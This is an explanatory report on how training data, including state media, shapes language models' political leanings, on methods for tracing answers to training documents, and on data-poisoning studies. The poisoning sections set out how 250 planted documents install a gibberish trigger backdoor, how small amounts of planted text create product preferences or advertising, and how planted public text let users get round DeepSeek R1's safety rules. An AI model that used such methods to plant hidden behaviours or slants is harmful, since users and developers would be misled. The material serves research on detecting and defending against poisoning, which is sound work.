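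The questions about other countries show that the models are not simply more positive about everything in Chinese. They don't rule out patriotism, because Chinese writers might praise their own country even with a free press. However, some of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which fits the friendly line of Chinese state media better than it fits patriotism. Even so, Chinese readers may have adopted that line from the media and repeated it in their own posts. Censorship also removes criticism that people would otherwise have published. State control therefore creates some of the "general sentiment" that is supposed to be the alternative explanation, and a comparison between languages can't separate the two.

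English text is also subject to state influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that Russia's English-language state media covers international affairs broadly. Governments that publish in English may make a model's English answers more favourable to them too, in which case the gap between languages would understate their influence.

The design does even less to rule out post-training as the cause, since a developer may have used mostly English examples to teach the model to discuss authoritarian governments frankly.

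The fifth study repeated the comparison with 822 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT mentioning Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and 130 such questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. This answers the objection that the researchers had written questions likely to produce the result, but it adds no evidence about the cause. The team also estimate that only 1.7 per cent of the Chinese-language conversations in their source began with a message about Chinese politics, and about half of those asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay.

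### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the press is the cause, the same gap should appear in other countries with state-controlled media. The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. The team asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in that language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to those in power than the answer in English.

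The study used 4,941 questions about these countries, but it has only 37 data points for the relationship with press freedom. Only six countries fall into the worst category of the index and six into the best. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from the others in wealth, in how much text their people publish online and in how well models handle their languages. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom. It also held with Spanish or Chinese in place of English, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

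Uneven post-training is a more serious rival explanation. Developers probably do much more post-training in English than in Turkmen. A model that has learned to call an autocrat an autocrat in English may not do so in Turkmen. It would then describe Turkmenistan's government more favorably in Turkmen even if it had never trained on state media. Uneven post-training would not produce this gap for a country with a free press and an elected government.

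The team also asked the models about the United States and China in all these languages, and in general the answers did not become more favourable as press freedom fell. That counts against the idea that models favour every government in languages they handle badly. In the languages of countries with less press freedom, however, the models were somewhat more favourable to China than they were in English. Both explanations predict this result, since the frankness the models learned in English may not have carried over, or the state media of those countries may themselves be friendly to China. Testing base models would help distinguish the two explanations.

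The team have since repeated the audit with newer models. Good Authority shows the results for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, and the relationship with press freedom remains. *Cross-National Audit*, part of the project's website, lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 among the models tested. A panel of six models from different developers judged most of the answers, so the result no longer depends on one judge. The rerun left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study judged refusals like any other answer. This makes little difference for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 per cent of the questions. But DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent, and if those were the most sensitive ones, the remaining answers could misrepresent its leaning.

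A smaller study avoids the effects of patriotism and political post-training by asking models about vaccination schedules. Countries recommend the same vaccine at different ages, so a model's answer can be compared with the official one. The team looked at schedules that differ from the American one, which was the models' most common answer in every language. They estimate that GPT-4o gives a country's own schedule 8 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of its language's speakers live there, and 17 per cent of the time when 98 per cent do. Health ministries seem to influence answers most where few other countries publish in their language. This makes it more plausible that governments influence political answers in the same way, though the models usually got these schedules wrong.

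Waight and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. Their collections capture only part of what the Chinese state does to the media, and none of their experiments can show how a real commercial model would answer if it had never trained on the products of state control. They argue that such control best explains all six results together. That is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect, but the studies provide little evidence of its size in any commercial model.

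### Pretraining or post-training

A leaning can also have causes at more than one stage of training. In one of the team's comparisons, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99 per cent of the questions. DeepSeek works under Chinese regulation, so the company might have produced this slant in post-training, but the slant might also come from a larger share of Chinese state text in the pretraining data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports high correlations for both stages in the Olmo models, and correlations like these can't show which stage caused a leaning.

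Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early experiment on pretraining. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models that are tiny by current standards, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then gave the models the political compass test, which has 62 statements and gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

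Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most other shifts were small. Adding more partisan text, or repeating it more often, did not push RoBERTa to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suspect that a leaning from the original pretraining is hard to change with a modest amount of later text. They also acknowledge that the test includes vague statements, has an unclear scoring system, and concentrates on Western debates.

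The team then trained several versions of RoBERTa on the same examples to detect misinformation. Versions previously trained on left-leaning text were stricter with false claims from right-leaning media and more lenient with those from outlets such as CNN. Versions previously trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. The differences from the earlier training therefore persisted after this shared training.

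The type of text matters as well as the amount. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) trained models on small collections of text about animal welfare and found that moral judgements changed a model's reasoning more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes. If that holds for other subjects, "Brindlow makes the best printer" would have more effect than a concrete description of the printer. The same difference might also help explain why scripted articles changed Llama 2 more than other news on similar topics.

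Other leanings first appear in post-training. The Allen Institute publishes its models' weights after each stage, and *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used them to find where a bias towards harmless options begins. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was no stronger after training on example answers than in the base model, but it jumped after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Olmo 3 32B Think, a version built for long reasoning, went through the same kinds of stage, but its bias stayed close to the base model's throughout. Instruct's answer pairs were ranked on conduct as a chat assistant, and Think's on quality of reasoning. The paper concludes that the content of the pairs, rather than the training method, probably caused the bias. The two versions also differed in their example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect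 of the pairs.

The later stages of post-training can leave a bias almost unchanged. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured social stereotypes in Olmo 2 1B with a test that pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. A score of 0.5 means the model has no overall preference. The model scored 0.591 after training on example answers and 0.599 after training on answer pairs, and stayed between those figures during the reinforcement learning that followed. Most of this bias must have come from the example answers or from pretraining.

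A cleaner method is to vary the data in one stage and hold everything else constant. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does this with examples that express the values of two groups. The model trains on an even mix in the earlier stages of post-training, and in most cases it then agrees about equally with both groups. The researchers change the mix only in the last stage, so a strong preference that appears afterwards almost certainly comes from that stage.

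Developers could run the same kind of test on pretraining data. The *TildeOpen LLM* team, for example, could train a small second model without their propaganda filter to see how much difference it makes. Ideally a developer would vary both stages at once, because their effects may not simply add up. Suppose a developer trains four models, with these invented results:

| Share of answers naming Brindlow | Post-training that accepts a list of printers | Post-training that rewards one firm recommendation |
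|---|---|---|
| Corpus without the promotional pages | 10% | 12% |
| Corpus with the promotional pages | 14% | 30% |

The pages add 4 points with the first kind of post-training and 18 with the second, which rewards a firm recommendation. Switching from the first kind to the second adds 2 points without the pages and 16 with them. No calculation can divide the full 20-point increase into a share for pretraining and a share for post-training, because most of it appears only when the pages and the reward are both present. The developer could remove most of it by changing either one.

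## Ranking training documents by their influence on an answer

An investigator who wants to retrain a model without certain pages first has to choose them from billions of documents. Training data attribution methods score training documents by their contribution to a given output, without retraining the model. The investigator supplies a question and the model's answer, such as "For a home office, buy a Brindlow", and the software lists the training documents with the highest scores.

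### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if the developer removed one training document and retrained the model. Statisticians devised the method in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

The formula treats a trained model as a balance. Every document pushes the weights in whatever direction would make its own text less surprising to the model, and at the end of training, in theory, all these pushes cancel out. If one document pushed a little less, the others would move the weights to a new balance, and the model would find the answer slightly more or less surprising. The influence of document z on answer q is

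influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- L is the loss, the model's average surprise at a text.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It is a list with one number for each weight, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. ∇L(q) is the same list for the answer.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures. It records how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
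- The small ᵀ is an instruction to multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

A positive score means removing the document would make the answer more surprising to the model, so the document supported the answer. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the estimated size of this change.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and predicts how many words of praise a printer review contains. It adds a if the printer is cheap and b if it is a Brindlow. It trains on 100 reviews. Eighty are about cheap printers from other companies and contain 2 words of praise on average. The other twenty are about expensive Brindlow printers. Ten contain 5 words of praise and ten contain 3.

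The loss on a review is half the squared error, so training converges to the averages, a = 2 and b = 4. The model predicts 2 + 4 = 6 words of praise for a cheap Brindlow. The investigator wants to trace an answer with 7 words of praise for a cheap Brindlow.

With this loss, the gradient for a weight is the prediction minus the true number if the model used that weight, and 0 if it didn't. For the answer, the gradient is 6 − 7 = −1 for both weights. Of the 100 reviews, 80 depend on a and 20 on b, so the curvature is 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b. The other two entries of H are 0 because no review depends on both weights. The corresponding entries of the inverse are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a and 1/0.2 = 5 for b.

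Now take two training reviews that each contain one more word of praise than the model predicts:

| | Brindlow review with 5 words of praise | Cheap-printer review with 3 words of praise |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for a and b | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Gradient multiplied by H⁻¹ | (0, −5) | (−1.25, 0) |
| Influence score | 5 | 1.25 |
| Estimated rise in the loss on the answer (score ÷ 100) | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
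| Actual rise after removing the review and refitting | 0.054 | 0.0127 |

The estimates are close to the actual changes. The Brindlow review has four times the influence of the other one, although the model's error was the same on both. Only twenty reviews determine b, while eighty determine a, so removing one review changes b more. Without the curvature term, which adjusts for this, both reviews would score 1.

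### Approximating the curvature

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has 49 quintillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested three common workarounds. Gradient similarity ignores the curvature, and would give the two reviews above equal scores. TrackStar compresses each gradient into a much shorter list and estimates the curvature from those lists. K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's part of H with two small tables, one for the numbers that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this cuts 281 trillion entries to about 34 million.

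Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a document's influence drops to almost nothing when its key phrases come in the opposite order from the answer. A page that reads "Brindlow makes the best cheap printer" might therefore get a low score for the answer "The best cheap printer is the Brindlow", though a human reader would pick it first. The low score could well be right, since models that train on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

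Even with these approximations, the software has to compute a gradient for every document it scores. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran attribution on models with up to 110 billion weights using four high-end processors, but each speed test scored only 512 pieces of training text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about six million times as many web documents. Researchers who study pretraining therefore usually score a sample, which may not include the documents that most influenced the answer.

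### Assumptions that real networks break

The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, as it did in the example. Developers usually stop training a large model well before that point. The loss is also flat or curves downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. Researchers can work around this by adding a constant to the curvature, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that such fixes change what the formula estimates.

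Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly on most of their tests. They attributed this to errors in approximating the curvature and uncertainty about whether training had converged. Their most basic objection was that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily bring a matching change in what the model writes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing documents or giving them more weight.

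Some newer methods follow a document's effect through every later step of training, so they don't need to assume that training has settled. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a different flaw in these methods. They assumed the simplest training procedure, whereas nearly all modern models use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries over momentum from earlier steps.

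The team corrected the formula and compared its scores with the real effect of leaving documents out. For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the size of the training steps. For a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. In tests on small image models, the estimates were worse for data from early in training, because each later step adds a small error. A web page from the first weeks of a long pretraining run would be among the hardest documents to score.

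### Word overlap, exact phrases and internal states

Cheaper methods skip the gradients. BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores a document by the words it shares with the answer. For each shared word it adds

rarity of the word × f(k + 1) / (f + k),

where f is the number of times the word appears in the document and k is a constant, often about 1.5. The full formula also adjusts for the document's length. A rare word such as "Brindlow" counts for a lot and "the" for almost nothing. One mention of Brindlow multiplies the word's rarity by 1, but ten mentions multiply it by only 2.2, so a page can't reach the top of the list just by repeating the brand name.

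BM25 doesn't use the model. It would produce the same ranking for a model that had never trained on any of the documents, so a high score isn't evidence that the model saw a document in training or that the document influenced the answer. Researchers use BM25 mainly as a baseline, and more elaborate methods often fail to beat it.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), searches trillions of training tokens for exact phrases from an answer, using the same kind of index as Infini-gram. Starting at each word of the answer, it finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the corpus, then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. It uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain the remaining runs. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one match for an answer about the singer Celine Dion is "Her career took off when she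 won the 1988".

As with other exact matches, the model might have written the same words without training on that document, and the tool fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name split a matching passage in two, and for passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did.

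Other methods compare internal states, the numbers that a network computes while it processes a text. A training document scores highly if it produces a state similar to the one the model had when it produced the answer. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared both the state at the end of the question and the gradient at the first word of the response. They mixed a small set of harmful examples into the data for fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on a finished model). For Llama 2 7B, 99.6 per cent of the method's top ten results were harmful examples, compared with 0.1 per cent for the standard influence function. The harmful examples were probably much more similar to one another than to the ordinary instructions in the data, which would make them unusually easy to find by similarity.

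### What repetition does to the scores

Advertisers and propagandists repeat themselves, so an attribution method has to work when many documents make the same claim. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on documents that taught these facts. The model couldn't have learned them anywhere else, so the team knew which documents each method should find.

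With one document per fact, a gradient-based method called TRAK put the right document first about 90 per cent of the time. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10 per cent of them appeared in its top fifty. For EK-FAC the share fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Comparing the models' final internal states worked badly throughout. BM25 did well, but each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the right documents. The name "Brindlow" would help in the same way, but a leaning towards lower taxes has no such name.

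The team traced part of the failure to the loss. The standard gradient at each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When the model is 99 per cent sure the next word is "Brindlow", this factor shrinks the gradient there to a hundredth of its size. The better a model has learned a claim, the less the words that state it count towards the document's score. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes their contribution with that of irrelevant words.

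Dropping the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The team also removed top-ranked documents from a separate collection of real facts and retrained the model. Removing the documents TRAK originally chose lowered the model's accuracy by 8 per cent, while removing those it chose without the factor lowered it by 40 per cent. The gradients evidently contained useful information, much of which the standard score failed to capture.

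### Removing facts and looking for them again

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar check on pretraining. They chose something a model could learn from text, such as the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and removed the sentences it could be learned from. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. If only the first model had learned it, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences among the most influential.

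The models were small GPT-2-type networks. Of the two used for facts, one was trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and the other on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The team removed every sentence that named both halves of a fact, and sentences that named only one half if that name was fairly rare.

Removing the supporting sentences reduced the models' accuracy surprisingly little. Among facts with at least ten such sentences, accuracy fell from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent for the first corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent for Wikipedia. The true loss may be larger, because removing "Warsaw" also removed a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. But the result agrees with Nadkarni and colleagues' finding that a model can learn a fact without sentences that state it. Only 52 facts in the first corpus and 261 in Wikipedia were learned with the sentences but not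 without them.

For those facts, at most 35 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences from the first corpus named both halves, and at most 26 per cent of those from Wikipedia did. That is far better than chance, since each search covered about five million sentences, but it is still a poor basis for blaming a particular source for an answer. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the team had scaled all gradients to the same length, so a single name in a very short sentence counted heavily.

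Sentences that name only Paris may have helped the model answer by making "Paris" a more likely word. If so, an influence function is correct to rank them highly. But an investigator looking for the source of the model's claim that Brindlow makes the best printer would get a list of warranty notices and delivery updates that only mention the brand. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such scores could lead to "unwarranted blame".

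Results were better for grammar in some cases. For phrases like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences contained the same construction. For "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent did, though many of the others contained something related, such as "the boy hurt his knee". The team trained each model only once. The pattern may also differ in larger models, where earlier research found that influential documents had a more abstract connection to the answer.

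They subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the statement from its influence on the right one, which would also be useful for tracing a brand preference. An investigator could score each document's influence on the answer "buy a Brindlow" and on the same answer with a rival's name, then subtract the second score from the first. This would cancel out the scores of pages that support both answers equally, which are probably about printers in general.

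### When the methods disagree

The choice of method can matter as much as the documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families, which use gradients, internal states, word overlap and embeddings respectively. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned 35 models with up to 8 billion weights and compared the methods' scores on 1,000 documents for each model.

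The study used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Only predictions between methods in the same family were consistently more than 75 per cent accurate. Between families, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other's rankings with more than 65 per cent accuracy. Across the full rankings, the correlation between gradients and embeddings was negligible. The study measured only how well the methods agreed, so it doesn't show which family best estimates the real effect of removing a document from the training data.

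Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. Suppose that each family has a 10 per cent chance of putting a Brindlow marketing page at the top of its list by luck, and that the four families err independently. A rival company that tries all four and publishes the most damaging list has a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of finding at least one with a Brindlow page at the top. Brindlow could also try all four and publish only the list that best clears its name. An honest investigator can guard against this by naming the method before running it and publishing the results of every method tried.

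### Scoring documents against a trait

Ranking documents by their influence on a single answer works better for tracing a fact than a political slant. A slanted answer about tariffs on printers contains many words about printers and trade, so documents on those subjects can score highly whatever their politics. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks documents by their influence on a trait.

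Some traits correspond to a direction in a model's internal state. To find the direction for flattery, for example, researchers can compare the average state when the model writes flattering answers with the average when it writes frank ones. If v is that direction and s is the internal state on a test question, then v · s measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts this measure into the influence function in place of the loss on the answer:

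influence on the trait = −∇(v · s)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The minus sign makes the score positive for documents that strengthen the trait.

The team fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on datasets in which half the examples were harmless. The other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes or objectionable opinions, any of which can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. The team then scored every example for "evil" or flattery, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest weakened the trait more than removing those that the standard influence function ranked highest. Training on only the worst 10 to 20 per cent of the examples could make a model more malicious than training on all of them.

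One test shows why the change helps. A model asked about revenge gave violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and the law. The standard influence function pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence instead pointed to examples about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, nearly all of them from the harmful half of the data.

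On a real collection of chatbot conversations, the advantage was less clear, and the best results came from a much simpler version that only measures how far the model's internal state for each document lies along the trait's direction. This version took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for the standard influence function. At those speeds, scoring Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents on the same equipment would take about 6 years with the simple version and 116 with the standard one. A large laboratory could spread the six years over a few hundred machines. But the simple version sometimes failed completely when the harmful data didn't resemble the trait, as with the mathematical mistakes.

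To trace a political slant, an investigator could build the direction from left-leaning and right-leaning answers on dozens of subjects. If all the left-leaning answers were about the climate, the direction would partly measure whether a text is about the climate, and weather reports would rank highly. Kowal and colleagues did not test their method on political slant or pretraining data. In their main experiments, half the examples were harmful, whereas an investigator searching a web corpus may be looking for a few pages in a million.

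*f-INE* (2025), which studies influence when training results vary by chance, tests something closer to political slant. It added 50 biased examples about each of several targets, including Joe Biden, to a clean set of instructions. One example lists two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, then says critics think they may be "more about optics than effective change". Training on such examples makes a model's answers about Biden more negative. But the biased examples name their target, so a word search would quickly narrow the list. A word search would help less with a general political leaning, because much of the text behind such a leaning would never mention the party it favours.

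### Why a leaning is harder to trace than a fact

One sentence can state a fact, but a leaning usually builds up from many texts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between facts and writing style. The researchers trained one small GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary books. To trace an answer, they briefly trained one copy of the model to make the answer more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranked the training passages by how differently the two copies predicted them.

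The researchers checked the ranking by training the original model for one more step on the top passages and measuring how much the probability of the answer changed. For facts, the top passage alone changed it by 134 per cent and the top twenty by 77 per cent, so one passage was enough. For style, the change grew from 98 per cent with one passage to 471 per cent with twenty. Random passages from the books also changed the probability by about 50 per cent, so part of the effect on style came from training on any literary text. The rest of the effect fits the team's view that the influence on style is spread over many passages. A political slant, which shows in tone and emphasis across many subjects, is probably more like a style than a fact.

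When influence is spread this thinly, the effect of a single document is too small to measure. If 4,000 promotional pages together produce the 12 points of Brindlow's leaning that lie in the weights, each page contributes 0.003 points on average. If repeated training runs typically differ by 2 points, it would take about seven million runs with a given page and seven million without it to have a good chance of detecting its effect. Whoever wrote a given page could truthfully say that the model would behave the same without it. Even if an attribution method ranked the pages perfectly, the top ten might account for only 0.03 of the 12 points.

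The investigator can instead add up the scores for a whole group, such as every page from shops that earn a commission on Brindlow printers. Random errors in the individual scores partly cancel out, but the total can be inaccurate for a large group because the formula assumes a tiny change. In the two-weight example, the ten most favourable Brindlow reviews have an estimated effect of 0.05 each, or 0.5 in total. Removing all ten and refitting lowers b from 4 to 3 and raises the loss on the answer by 1.5, three times the estimate.

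*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared influence estimates for groups of training examples with the actual effects of removing those groups, using real datasets and models much simpler than today's chatbots. The estimates could be far off in size, but they correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects. The paper also showed mathematically that this correlation need not hold in general. Group scores are therefore most useful for choosing which group to leave out first when retraining the model, which remains the standard way to test whether a group caused an answer.

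The investigator has to define the group without looking at the scores, because the highest-scoring pages will add up to a large total whoever wrote them. Kowal and colleagues grouped documents by shared features in another model's internal states, and an investigator could also group them by website, publisher or date. A fair comparison would set the commission-earning shops against an equally large group of independent printer reviews. Grouping by subject will miss documents with no visible link to printers, which can also pass on a preference.

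## Small amounts of planted text in very large corpora

Planted material is text that someone puts where developers will collect it for training, in order to change what models say. It may be a tiny fraction of a corpus, but it could still do harm if a small amount of text is enough to change a model. Finding it is a separate problem, and the difficulty depends largely on how much planted text there is and how large the corpus is.

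### Gibberish after a trigger phrase

The best-known figure is 250 planted documents, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They studied a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training text that were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size.

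The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest one. Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. They found the same when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger corpora safer.

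A slant differs from these behaviours in two ways. A trigger can be a phrase that hardly any other document contains, so the rest of the corpus does nothing to counteract it, however large the corpus is. But many documents discuss printers, and some praise Brindlow's rivals, so they can counteract a planted preference for Brindlow. A backdoor also stays hidden until somebody types the trigger, while a general preference for Brindlow would show up in ordinary answers.

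The team did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The fact that one crawl contained 40,000 Pravda pages, 160 times as many as 250, therefore does not show that they are enough to slant a model.

There is at least one reported case outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how text that the security researcher Pliny the Liberator put in public code repositories entered the training data of DeepSeek R1 and let users get round the model's safety rules. This was also a hidden weakness for users to exploit, and it wouldn't have affected the answers given to people who didn't know about it.

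### Preferences between products

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted preferences of the kind Brindlow might want, such as for HP printers over Epson ones. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which was planted text about 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers when asked new questions about the same products and facts, even without a trigger. But 0.1 per cent was 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much text as in the 250 documents. At 0.001 per cent, the team tested only whether a trigger made the models produce gibberish, and that effect also survived post-training.

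After estimating how many planted comments would reach a corpus, Graf and colleagues tested how such comments would affect models trained on it. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights, using about 40 tokens of text per weight. The planted passages favoured one of two well-known companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. The team measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a passage favouring that company than to the same passage with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text did so 51 to 57 per cent of the time, close to chance. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, averaged over three pairs of companies.

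| Weights in the model | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens (approximate) | Points added before post-training | Points added after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
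| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before post-training, the results resemble those of Souly and colleagues. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model nearly as far as 280,000 moved a model with eleven times as many weights and eleven times as much training text. The largest model moved 11 points with 520,000 planted tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. So the amount of planted text, rather than its share of the corpus, seems to matter for preferences as it does for gibberish, at least when a model starts with no preference between the two companies. The test was favourable, though, because the questions had the same format as the planted passages.

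Post-training removed most of the effect in the larger models. In the largest, an effect of 2 or 3 points remained, whether the model had trained on 500,000 planted tokens or 50 million. With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, an effect that small could be chance. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted, but they used different post-training data and a different test, either of which might explain the disagreement. Neither team trained a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

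### False statements

False text has less effect on a model that has already learned the correct answer than on one that has learned no answer. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on texts about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. Some of the texts gave the right answer and others gave a plausible wrong one. The models chose the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the texts were false, 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and more than 55 per cent when 90 per cent or more were false.

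The number of false texts rose together with their share, so these figures alone can't show which mattered. But when every text was false, the models began to change visibly after about 100,000 tokens. The full run with 10 per cent false texts would also have contained a little over 100,000 false tokens, yet few answers changed. The true statements apparently counteracted the false ones. If so, someone who wanted a model to get the capital of France wrong would have to outweigh a vast number of pages that get it right, whereas there might be almost no pages contradicting a rumour that Brindlow ink causes asthma. The percentages don't apply to a web corpus, because the extra training covered only these 52 facts.

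False statements may also do more damage if they agree with one another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), researchers trained small models on problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights preferred the correct answer 59 per cent of the time, but the smallest models did no better than chance. In a further test on larger models, the wrong answers followed a learnable pattern, and the correct answers lost their advantage over wrong answers as a group. A propaganda network repeats the same story, so its falsehoods are more like the patterned errors than the varied mistakes of careless writers are.

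The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001 per cent of a training corpus. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts, which testers write to provoke bad answers, rose by 4.8 per cent. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the increase.

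Alber and colleagues then screened the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The screen caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful. This protects patients but doesn't identify the documents responsible, because it checks only what the model writes. It also needs a large body of agreed facts, so it could not be used to judge whether Brindlow makes the best printer or whether a tariff is fair.

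### Advertisements in post-training data

Far fewer examples can be enough in post-training, where the datasets are much smaller. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, planted 25 examples among about 10,000 used to teach a model to follow instructions. The planted examples advertised an invented shop called Gibble in summaries of product reviews. After training, 69.4 per cent of the model's review summaries contained the advertising. In one example, a customer complained that a glass product had shattered, and the summary suggested looking for a better one at Gibble. The team then trained a smaller model on the first model's answers, a common way to make a cheaper model, and the figure rose to 76.9 per cent. Neither model advertised Gibble in other kinds of task.

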